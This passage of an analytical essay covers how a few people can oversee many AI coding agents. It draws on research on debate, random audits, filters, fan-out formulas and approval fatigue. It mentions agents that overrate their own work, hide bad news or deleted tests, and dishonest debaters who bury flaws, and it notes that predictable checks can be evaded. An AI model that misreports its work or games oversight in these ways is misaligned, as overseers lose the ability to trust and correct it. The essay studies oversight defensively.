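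The theorem cannot give the number of tokens of reporting that twelve agents need, because agents are not linear systems and their errors do not grow by a known factor at each step. A wrong line of code may do nothing for a week and then crash the product, or the agent may notice it and fix it without help. The state of a software project also can't be reduced to a short list of numbers, and nobody knows in advance which parts of a log will reveal an error. Even for nonlinear physical systems, *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, by Nair, Evans and colleagues, had to assume smooth behaviour that the controller could fully observe, among other conditions.

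As a rough guide, the amount of reporting the controller needs depends on how fast errors spread when nobody corrects them, which may have little to do with how much the agents write. An agent that works on its own copy of the code until its tests pass needs less reporting than one that edits files the others are using. The needs of separate agents add up, and if the reports fall far enough short of the total, a better format will not help. The controller then has to run fewer agents or slow the spread of errors.

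### Narrow reports as protection

A narrow channel can also protect the overseer from manipulation. Alignment researchers debated this in 2018 while discussing Paul Christiano's proposal to answer hard questions with many copies of one careful reasoner, each working on a small part. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a series of messages that makes a copy stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Asking ten copies instead of one is no defence, because the same argument would persuade all ten.

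A *high-bandwidth overseer* reads as much material as it can in the time it has, perhaps 15 minutes or a day. A *low-bandwidth overseer* accepts only messages from a limited set, small enough that people can search it for attacks beforehand. Christiano estimated that ten people could try about two million random messages a year, and that a deliberate search would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random trials. He felt fairly safe with a set of 100 million messages and fairly unsafe with one of 10^30. These are one researcher's guesses, and the true limit could fall between those two sizes or outside them.

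If they are roughly right, almost any written report allows too many possible messages. Picking one message out of 100 million takes 27 bits, about as much information as ten words of English carry. In DACS, the fields for state and urgency allow only 12 combinations, but the 100-token summary allows far more than 10^30 different texts. This is a particular concern when the controller is itself a language model, because it may mistake a sentence in a report for an instruction.

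Narrow messages also limit what an overseer can judge. Christiano gives the example of translation, which he credits to the researcher Wei Dai. If no translator may look at a whole sentence, the quality falls, and if the work is split finely enough, the system may be unable to translate French at all and only able to suggest a dictionary. Likewise, an engineer who sees the rewritten module one line at a time cannot tell whether its design makes sense. People often know how to do a task without being able to break it into steps.

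Christiano was willing to lose such abilities if enough copies of the limited overseer could still reason their way to any level of skill and learn to use outside expertise. The main open question is whether they could. Sceptics doubted such a system could compete with less restricted ones. They also argued that an attack might work on the group as a whole even if no member saw all of it. Christiano later wrote that his method of splitting up questions could not work by itself, though he still found the general approach plausible.

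A company running coding agents can use more than one kind of overseer. One model could read an agent's full log and reply only with a verdict from a short list, with no power to spend money or accept changes. The controller would act on the verdict without seeing the log. A misleading log could still lead to a wrong verdict, but instructions in the log could not reach the controller.

### When agents write their own reports

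In DACS, the agent under review writes its own status entry, sets its own urgency and decides when to ask for help. Patel tested whether the controller gave good answers, but not whether the entries were true. Agents often mislabel their own progress and overrate their finished work, so there is good reason to doubt the entries. An agent whose training rewards it for getting work accepted may also have a reason to leave out bad news.

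Fixed fields help because an agent then has to state something false to hide a fact, instead of just leaving it out. If the report has a field for the number of tests the agent deleted, the agent has to enter a number, and software can compare it with the log. For facts like this, it is even better to have the software fill in the field instead of the agent.

A separate model can write the summary instead. In RCR-Router, a dedicated agent turns the other agents' output into records with a role, a stage, a time and a short statement. Liu and colleagues used the same records for every method in their controlled comparison, so they did not test whether a separate model writes more accurate summaries.

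An independent summariser is also expensive, because it has to read all 480,000 tokens. Even at a tenth of the controller's price per token, this would cost as much as having the controller read 48,000 tokens. The summariser should work from commands and their results as well as the agent's explanations, or it may only reword the agent's mistaken account.

The controller can also open raw logs at random and compare them with the reports. The software that runs the agents should store the logs and choose which ones to open, so that no agent can alter a log or predict which report the controller will check. In the running example, the controller could read a status entry for every change (12,000 tokens), hold three focus sessions (30,600) and open two logs at random (16,000), using 58,600 tokens an hour in total. But two logs out of 60 changes is a small sample. If one agent misreports one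 change in 20, the controller would take about 120 working hours on average, or three weeks of eight-hour days, to open the log of a misreported change.

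## Choosing how much to check and what to check

Opening two logs an hour at random takes weeks to turn up a rare misreport, and the engineer who reads the agents' finished changes faces similar odds. The twelve agents submit 60 changes an hour, and the engineer can read 10. Suppose the engineer also spots only 80 per cent of the faults in the changes he reads. (That figure is invented, but a company can estimate its own by slipping known faults into the queue.)

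### What random checks find

If the engineer picks the 10 changes at random, the chance of catching one particular fault is

10/60 × 0.8 = 0.133

and the chance of catching a fault at least once when it occurs *k* times is 1 − (1 − 0.133)^*k*.

| Times the fault occurs | Chance of catching it at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 5 | 51% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 40 | 99.7% |

An agent that makes the same mistake in every change makes it 5 times an hour, or 40 times in a working day. Random checks will almost certainly reveal the mistake by evening, and the engineer can then search the earlier changes for it. But the engineer will miss a one-off fault 87 per cent of the time, and would have to read 37 or 38 of the 60 changes to catch it even half the time.

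The formula assumes that the engineer has an independent 80 per cent chance of noticing a fault each time. If the engineer never notices certain kinds of fault, and these make up a fifth of the total, the chances for 5 and 10 occurrences drop to 48 and 67 per cent, and they cannot exceed 80 per cent however many times a fault occurs.

Network engineers have long logged only a sample of traffic, accepting that they will miss most individual packets. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of logging one packet in every 1,000. If packets are chosen at random, this has a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one packet from a stream of 1,000, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching any particular packet.

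#### Actions that nobody can undo

Finding a fault afterwards helps only if someone can still repair the damage. In March 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Deleting a database, sending money and publishing a software package are also hard to reverse, and an agent may do each only once, so random checks are unsuitable for these actions. The software that runs the agents should hold each such action until someone approves it.

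If one change in 60 contains such an action, checking it takes 6 minutes of the engineer's hour and leaves time for nine other changes. The engineer would still approve 20 per cent of the bad changes. A second reader who makes independent mistakes would cut that to 4 per cent.

Taking away the agents' ability to perform the action requires even fewer resources. It makes sense to do this for the obvious irreversible actions, which anyone can list in advance, and to monitor the rest. Some people argue that companies should rely on such restrictions instead of monitoring, but Srikumar and Nguyen correctly reply that restrictions work only against failures that someone predicted.

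### Filters and false alarms

A *filter* is an automatic check that uses little computing and selects which changes the engineer looks at. Suppose 2 per cent of changes are bad, and the filter flags 90 per cent of the bad ones and 10 per cent of the good ones.

| Per hour | 12 agents | 60 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 60 | 300 |
| Bad changes | 1.2 | 6 |
| Bad changes flagged | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| Good changes flagged | 5.9 | 29.4 |
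| Flagged changes the engineer reads | all 7 | 10 of 35 |
| Share of bad changes caught | 72% | 21% |

With twelve agents, the engineer can read everything the filter flags, so the share of bad changes caught is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. That is more than five times the share that random checks catch, and it takes less reading. The engineer can keep up with about 17 agents. With 60, there is time to read only 10 of the 35 flagged changes, and the share caught falls to 21 per cent. Missed bad changes rise from one every three hours with twelve agents to almost five an hour with 60.

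The engineer spends most of their time on false alarms. The filter flags a tenth of the good changes, but good changes outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so about 85 per cent of the flagged changes are fine. With 60 agents, a filter that flagged every bad change would raise detection only from 21 to 23 per cent. Cutting false alarms from 10 per cent of good changes to 1 per cent would raise detection to 72 per cent.

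Most filters can trade one kind of error for the other. Suppose a stricter setting flags 70 per cent of bad changes and 1 per cent of good ones. Detection would be 56 per cent with either 60 agents or twelve, compared with 21 per cent for 60 agents and 72 per cent for twelve under the looser setting. The right setting therefore depends on how much the engineer can read, and whoever adds agents should adjust the filter at the same time.

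False alarms also make up a larger share of flagged changes as the agents improve. If only 0.2 per cent of changes were bad, the filter would still flag six an hour, but only one flagged change in 56 would be bad, compared with one in six or seven before. Srikumar and Nguyen describe this problem in security teams, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the important ones, partly from fatigue.

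A second filter can recheck what the first one flags. If it were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, the 35 flagged changes from 60 agents would shrink to about 8, and detection would rise to 65 per cent. If both filters made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing. This arrangement also saves computing, because the filter that needs more computing runs on only a small share of the work. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used it to cut the overhead of one of its safety filters from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent.

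### What a check is worth

The expected saving from reading a change is

chance that it is bad × chance that the reader notices × loss if nobody does

Suppose an uncaught fault costs 50 dollars on average, and a review costs 6 dollars, or six minutes at 60 dollars an hour.

| Change the engineer reads | Chance that it is bad | Expected saving | Loss per fault at which reading pays |
|---|---|---|---|
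| Picked at random | 2% | $0.80 | $375 |
| Flagged | 15.5% | $6.20 | $48 |
| Not flagged | 0.23% | $0.09 | $3,300 |

A random check therefore loses 5.20 dollars, and a check on a flagged change gains 20 cents. That gain is too small to rely on, because if 1.9 per cent of changes were bad instead of 2, the saving would be 5.94 dollars, less than the check costs. By the same calculation, a second engineer for the 60 agents would save about 62 dollars an hour and cost 60.

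The loss from a fault also varies widely around the average. A fault in the documentation might cost 5 dollars, and one in the payment code might cost 5,000. Reading a flagged documentation change would then save 62 cents, while reading an *unflagged* payment change would save about 9 dollars. The engineer should therefore rank changes by the chance of a fault multiplied by the loss, and not by the filter's score alone. For whole deployments, Srikumar and Nguyen similarly recommend the heaviest monitoring where the stakes are highest. They complain that companies now tend to choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets.

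When the engineer doesn't have time for every worthwhile check, the true cost of a check is the shadow price of the engineer's time, not the 6-dollar wage.

### Why some random checks must stay

On these numbers, reading an ordinary unflagged change costs 6 dollars and saves 9 cents. The engineer should still read some at random, because only random checks measure what the filter misses. If the engineer read only flagged changes, the records would contain only faults that the filter can detect, and a filter that missed a whole class of faults would appear to work perfectly. Planting known faults is a useful test, but it covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

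With twelve agents, the engineer has time to check only three unflagged changes an hour, so measuring the filter's accuracy is slow. At the assumed accuracy, the engineer would find a fault that the filter had missed about once every 184 hours, or 23 working days. If the filter's catch rate fell from 90 to 50 per cent, perhaps because a new model made different mistakes, the engineer would find one about every 37 hours. If a month of 480 random checks turned up no faults, and 2 per cent of all changes were still bad, the engineer could be 95 per cent confident only that the filter catches at least 65 per cent of bad changes.

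Concentrating these checks on changes that look difficult can let errors accumulate unseen in the changes that are checked less often. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a system learns the right answer only for the items it asks about. Asking more often about some items, such as hard ones, has practical benefits, but when an adversary chooses the items, the best strategy is to ask about every item with the same probability. A sensible compromise is to let the filter direct most of the reading and pick the remaining checks at random.

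All the methods in this section give less protection if agents can predict which items someone will check.

### Agents that ask for help

An agent could also choose what the overseer checks, by asking for help when it is unsure. This would save the most attention if the agent asked less and less often as it learned, without ever making a disastrous mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when that is possible.

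In this model, an agent makes *T* successive decisions. Each time, it either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do in that situation. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. The product of the probabilities for all *T* decisions is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. The aim is for two quantities to shrink to zero as *T* grows: the gap between the mentor's chance and the agent's, and the share of decisions on which the agent asks.

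Their first theorem shows that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. One of two actions is right in each section, and knowing which one doesn't help with the other sections. If there are 10,000 sections and a million decisions, and the agent asks 1,000 times, it has to guess in at least nine tenths of the sections. Each time it acts on a wrong guess, it may add only a few chances in 100,000 of catastrophe, but it does so about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 80,000.

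The second theorem gives conditions under which both aims are achievable:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy. It does not have to be perfect, but the guarantee is only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor.
- The policy belongs to a known set that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are not disastrous. (The technical condition is a finite *Littlestone dimension*, or a finite *VC dimension* if the situations are not too concentrated on a few points.)
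- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization*. The extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

Their method resembles the engineer's mixture of checks. The agent asks the mentor at random with a fixed probability, and uses the answers to give more weight to candidate policies that agree with the mentor. It also asks when it intends to take an action but the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. The random questions keep the number of mistakes small, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit the harm from each mistake.

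#### How quickly the questions become rarer

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else, and the 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards when its actions permanently change its surroundings. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that it can, under similar assumptions. They also tightened the limit on questions. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the share of decisions on which the agent asks is at most about

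*T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2))

leaving out constant factors. The table shows what this means.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of a million decisions on which the agent may ask | Decisions needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^4 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^22 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^202 |

A coding task surely takes more than ten numbers to describe, so the theorem guarantees almost no saving for the twelve agents. The guaranteed gap in safety closes just as slowly. These are upper limits, so a real agent might need far fewer questions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

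The agent must also recognise unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues note that this requires only a measure of distance to the nearest earlier case, not a full understanding of which features matter, though they concede that even that measure is far from trivial to obtain. Language-model agents are also poor at judging their own chances of success. The 2024 paper suggests that if there is no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application altogether, and an engineer who misses a fifth of all faults would not meet that standard.

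#### Making the agent wary of novelty

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that does not use the distance measure. The agent keeps a weighted collection of possible models of the world and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats rewards as low as −*L* as possible, where *L* is large. After a long run of high rewards, a new scheme could raise its reward only slightly but could lower it a great deal. When its highest expected value falls to −1 or lower, the agent hands control to a mentor.

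The agent also hands over to a mentor at random, with probability *t*^(−1/3) at step *t*, so that it can learn from what the mentors do. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps. They also prove that, when acting on its own, the agent is never the first to do something that a short computer program could recognise. The mentors only have to know a safe action, not recognise every dangerous one. The guarantee doesn't cover harm that only a long program could recognise.

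The mentors' share of the work shrinks to zero, but slowly. At step 1,000,000, the chance of starting a random handover is only 1 per cent, but for an agent that looks roughly 100 steps ahead (a discount factor of 0.99), the theorem's schedule makes each handover last about 230 steps. The mentors would therefore still be in control about 70 per cent of the time, and at step one billion about a quarter of the time.

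The ideal version of this agent is also impossible to compute. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) asks when an agent with a learned predictor would make the same decision to hand over. The two are certain to agree if the ideal expected value differs from the threshold by more than

(*L* + 1)*b* + ζ

where *b* limits the predictor's error and ζ limits the error in planning. With *L* = 99, *b* = 0.01 and perfect planning, the margin is 1. With the threshold at −1, agreement is then certain only for values below −2 or above 0. Making the agent more cautious by raising *L* therefore requires a more accurate predictor.

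### Letting a rival agent point to the fault

Random checks are unlikely to find one wrong step among thousands. A second agent that has read all the steps could point to it. This is the idea behind *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person with much less time or ability decides which is right.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved how little the person has to read. In the simplest version, the debate goes as follows:

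1. The first model does the task and writes out every step, with enough detail for a person to judge each one.
2. The second model accepts the result or names one step that it considers wrong.
3. The person checks only that step.

An honest second model can win by pointing to a mistake in the work, while an honest first model whose work is correct wins whichever step its rival picks. The number of human judgements is therefore the same for a task with a hundred steps as for one with a million. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest model also needs little more computation than the task takes, even against a dishonest rival with unlimited computing power.

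In the running example, a reviewing agent would pick out one disputed step in each change. If each dispute took a minute to settle, the engineer could give a judgement on all 60 changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mainly intend this method for training, where human judgements become the reward for both models. Once the models are in use, no human judge takes part, and users trust the first model's answer unless the second objects.

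#### When human judgement varies

A second theorem drops the simple version's assumption that a person always gives the same answer to the same question. The first model must now estimate how likely people are to agree with each step. In one example, it reviews research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because it estimates a 75 per cent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the method. If the second model objects, several people judge the study, and the first model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

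The number of judgements now grows with *K*², where *K* measures how sensitive the result is to small shifts in people's answers. If every probability moves by at most 1 percentage point, the chance of a given final result moves by less than *K* points. As long as *K* stays fixed, the number of judgements still does not depend on the length of the task. But for a task of 100 steps that fails if any one of them is wrong, *K* can be close to 100. *K*² is then close to 10,000, and checking every step would take fewer judgements.

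A constant amount of human judgement can still be large. With the constants printed in the protocol and *K* = 1, settling one dispute takes about 20 million samples of human judgement. Constants in such proofs are usually much larger than necessary, and the version that the researchers checked by computer uses different ones. The theorem therefore shows how the amount of human judgement needed grows, but it can't be used to estimate how many people to hire.

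Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of the debate the judge has to inspect. For a task that a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute, the judge inspects at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits, 20 of which give the location of the disputed gate. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is not yet known whether debates between real language models can come close to it. A person also needs longer to judge a line of code than a logic gate.

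#### Arguments with hidden flaws

Doubly-efficient debate requires the first model to write out the complete argument. For a large code change, that means documenting how and why every piece works. An older form, *recursive debate*, avoids this by letting the models expand only the part in dispute. For example, the reviewing model might claim that a function returns a wrong value. The coding model traces the function, the reviewer disputes one call to a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the product uses a different version of the library. The judge then only has to check which version the product uses.

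Recursive debate has a serious weakness, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest model can break an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the false one. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime. The dishonest model claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. One of those claims must be false, but the honest model would have to find a factor to show which one, and that could take too long for any computer. The problem has also appeared in experiments with debate.

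*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a reply. The second model gives a probability for each part of the argument instead of having to find the flaw, and the first model has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong, and in which direction. Suppose one of ten parts is false and neither model can tell which. The second model gives each part a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever part the first model picks, the estimate will probably be off by only 10 points, so the first model receives very little reward.

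The drawback is that some correct arguments also lose. An honest first model is sure to win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts cannot change the conclusion much. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

The corrected theorem is still far from practical. The second model's computation grows with *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts at each split. This expression equals 128 for two parts and over 10 billion for ten. The theorem's guaranteed reward for an honest first model also shrinks with every level of splitting. In the paper's example of a fairly stable argument, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and reversing that majority would require errors in a quarter of those studies.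 For an argument that stable with ten levels of splitting, the theorem would guarantee a reward of about 1 in 4 million, which would be hard to detect in training.

Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscation problem in 2020, commented on the researchers' own summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She admired the formal work but wanted more experiments, and did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. Her view seems fair because the theorem assumes a lot about what the models can compute and how training rewards them.

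#### Doing without a rival

Debate also needs two models of similar ability, at least one of which has a reason to be truthful. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that this is realistic and show what a single untrusted model can prove to a person. Their main condition is that the result is *robust*, meaning it would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements behind it were wrong.

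Spot checks are enough when a result can survive some wrong answers. Suppose it can survive errors in 5 per cent of them. A dishonest model then has to falsify more than 5 per cent to change the result, and checking 60 answers at random will expose at least one false answer about 95 per cent of the time, whether there are a thousand answers or a million. The full method also has to verify that the model asked the right questions, which is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no such method works for every task. If the result depends on every answer, the person has to check them all.

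Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and one mistaken answer should not be able to overturn a result. Having several people answer each question and taking the majority answer can also make a task more robust. This approach suits a survey of research papers better than software, where one wrong line can break the whole program. For the rewrite in Job A, a rival agent that searches for the bad line is more promising than spot checks, if it is capable enough to find it.

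All these methods depend on the person's verdict. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as one of debate's requirements, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments and a guarantee that training explores enough possible answers. Irving calls systematic bias in human judges a "big issue". He gives the example of judges who use such methods to oversee automated safety research and may want to believe that a new safety scheme works. Random errors average out over many judges, but a shared bias does not, and a debater can learn to exploit it.

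## How many agents one person can supervise

A good protocol can cut the time a judgement takes to a minute, but a person still has to make the judgement and then turn to the next agent. Robotics researchers faced the same problem about twenty years ago, when they wanted one operator to run several robots or drones at once.

### The fan-out formula

Their formula uses two times. *Neglect time* is how long an agent can usefully work without attention. *Interaction time* is how long the overseer needs to deal with it before leaving it alone again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define the *fan-out*, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively, as

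fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Each coding agent in the running example takes 12 minutes to produce a change, and the engineer takes 6 minutes to read it, so the fan-out is 12/6 + 1 = 3. While the engineer reads one agent's change, the other two agents are working. (By the earlier count, two agents were enough to fill the engineer's hour. Those agents went straight on to their next change, whereas here each agent stops until the engineer has dealt with its last one.)

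To supervise all twelve, the engineer would need agents that can work unattended for 66 minutes, or would have to review each change in about 65 seconds. A combination would also work, such as 33 minutes of unattended work and 3 minutes of review.

The two times are hard to change separately. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might run alone for a long time, but writing the orders would take so much effort that the fan-out would fall. A coding agent that needs a ten-page specification has the same drawback. Splitting the work into smaller tasks doesn't help by itself, because if both times halve, their ratio stays the same and the engineer has to switch between agents twice as often. Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of agents, since the overseer has to remember what each one is doing.

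Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses *activity time*, how long a robot can act before it needs a new command. An agent may run for three hours without stopping, but if it often goes wrong after 20 minutes, its neglect time is closer to 20 minutes.

### When agents have to wait

The formula assumes that the overseer attends to each agent as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that drones often have to wait, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. They add the wait to the interaction time:

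fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

If each coding agent waits 6 minutes on average, the fan-out drops from 3 to 12/12 + 1 = 2.

This correction suits drones, which can miss a target or fly into danger while they wait. A waiting coding agent loses only time, so the engineer could run more than two and let some sit idle. The table shows what happens if working times and review times vary randomly around their averages of 12 and 6 minutes.

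| Agents | Changes read per hour | Average wait for the engineer | Share of time each agent works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | none | 67% |
| 2 | 6.0 | 2 minutes | 60% |
| 3 | 7.9 | 5 minutes | 53% |
| 4 | 9.0 | 9 minutes | 45% |
| 6 | 9.9 | 18 minutes | 33% |
| 12 | 10.0 | 54 minutes | 17% |

A fourth agent still adds about one change an hour, so a fan-out of 3 is not a sharp limit, but going from six agents to twelve adds almost nothing. Olsen and Goodrich call this levelling-off the performance plateau and suggest finding it by adding robots until the results stop improving. With twelve agents, each spends 83 per cent of its time waiting or under review, close to the share of time spent waiting in Anthropic's interactive Claude sessions.

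Agents that keep submitting changes without waiting produce a queue instead. In the simplest queueing model, where changes arrive at random and review times vary widely, an engineer who can read 10 changes an hour clears a change in an average of

1 / (10 − *a*) hours

where *a* is the number of changes that arrive per hour. With 7 arrivals, a change takes 20 minutes to clear, counting both the wait and the review. With 9 it takes an hour, and with 9.5 it takes two hours. Delays grow this fast because changes come in bursts, and a nearly full schedule leaves few quiet spells in which to catch up. If every review took exactly 6 minutes, the delays would be about 13 minutes with 7 arrivals and 63 minutes with 9.5, which is milder but follows the same pattern.

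At the 60 changes an hour that the twelve agents actually submit, the queue keeps growing, so the delay never settles to an average. After one eight-hour day, the unread changes would take 40 hours to read.

### What the drone and robot experiments found

In the earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell review, one operator controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft, or from 1 to 8 ground vehicles, depending on how much the machines could do alone. Several studies found that operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. For the engineer, that limit is 42 minutes of reading an hour, enough for seven changes.

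In Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment, one person supervised four simulated drones that had to hit air-defence targets at set times. The drones flew a prepared route by themselves. The operator changed the plan when something unexpected happened and, at some levels of automation, gave the orders to arm and fire. Including the waiting times in their model cut the predicted number of drones one person could control by up to 67 per cent. The largest source of delay was operators failing to notice that a drone needed them. Even when automation left the operator only exceptions to handle, the predicted number fell by 36 per cent.

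If a formula gave a limit of twelve agents, the same percentages would reduce it to about four, or about eight with supervision by exception. These are predictions from a model. The operators always had four drones, so the experiment did not test what happens when someone is given too many.

Some of this delay is easy to remove for coding agents, because software can alert the engineer when an agent stops. Alerting the engineer is much harder when an agent keeps working confidently on the wrong thing.

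The formula also assumes that the machines are alike and independent. Agents fixing separate bugs nearly meet that assumption, but if several agents are rewriting one module, the engineer can't judge one agent's change without knowing what the others have done. So the true fan-out for Job A is probably below 3. Researchers are still revising the formula, and *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a model that predicts more accurately than the usual ones based on neglect time.

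### When approval becomes automatic

The example so far assumes that the engineer reviews the fiftieth change as carefully as the first. But many coding agents ask a person for permission before running a risky command, and people who get many such requests start to approve them without reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this approval fatigue.

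Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats each request to a person as using up part of a limited stock of attention, and asks how many requests are best. He chose 125 possible actions of a coding agent, mostly hard cases, and labelled each as safe, needing approval or forbidden. A language model scored the risk of most actions, and simple rules scored the clear ones. The system sent every action above a chosen score to a reviewer and let the rest run.

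With a reviewer who never makes mistakes, the cheapest policy was to send almost everything, because Turan set the cost of letting a forbidden action run at 50 times the cost of a false alarm. He then simulated a reviewer who tires. After *n* reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*), but never above 1 or below 0.2

where *C* is the number of reviews that the person can do before tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, 60 per cent at the 45th, and only 20 per cent from the 65th on.

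| Reviews before tiring | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when sending everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As the system sends more actions for review, safety first improves and then gets worse. Requests about harmless actions use up attention that the reviewer later needs for dangerous ones.

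Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the fatigue he assumed, which he did not measure in people. In his formula the reviewer never recovers, even after a lunch break or a night's sleep. With rest, the best share to send would probably be higher. The 64 per cent figure is therefore not reliable enough to copy, but the direction of the result is believable, and a company can check it by planting known faults at different times of day. If the engineer catches 80 per cent of them in the morning and 50 per cent in the late afternoon, the afternoon's reviews are worth much less than the schedule assumes.

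Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict one concerned with compliance. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones. If they differ as widely, a company that adds a second reviewer also needs a written rule about which risks to accept.

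### How developers supervise agents in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. They put more effort into preparation: writing standing instructions, listing forbidden actions, agreeing on a plan with the agent and cutting the job into small pieces. They reviewed the result once the agent had finished.

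Reviewing took more effort than the finished code might suggest. One developer who wanted to change a font size spent a long time finding out how the code worked, because the agent had written it. Others said they had to reread all of the work after sending it back, since the agent might have changed other parts too. If the engineer in the example sends half of the changes back once, and each second reading also takes 6 minutes, an accepted change takes 9 minutes on average, so the engineer can finish fewer than seven an hour.

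The developers saved time with four shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had done what its plan described, and checked the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the programming language or library themselves.

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as a necessary adaptation to more material than anyone can read. The defence works fairly well for skimming, which at least uses the developer's own judgement. It is weakest for unfamiliar languages, where the developer is least able to notice a fault. One interviewee shipped a feature in a language he had started learning a month earlier, and said the lines "looked legit". Another developer, however, read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly what the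 code did.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which is probably why they saw little need to watch them. Longer tasks would make watching and reviewing harder.

Danjou, a company head who runs between five and twenty agents, gives a similar account in *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*. He can cope with about six on a good day. With too many, he loses track of what some of them are doing and approves emails he hasn't really read. His agents come back for a decision after a couple of minutes. By the fan-out formula, he has about 24 seconds for each decision when he runs six, so even on a good day he is either making very easy decisions or not fully supervising all six.

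### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence against the more pessimistic reading comes from a software company that set out to double its output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number of pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review before they enter the product) per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

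The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. It should have risen if overloaded reviewers had been letting through many more faults. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

But the reviewers did not read twice as carefully, or even twice as much:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
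| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automatic AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

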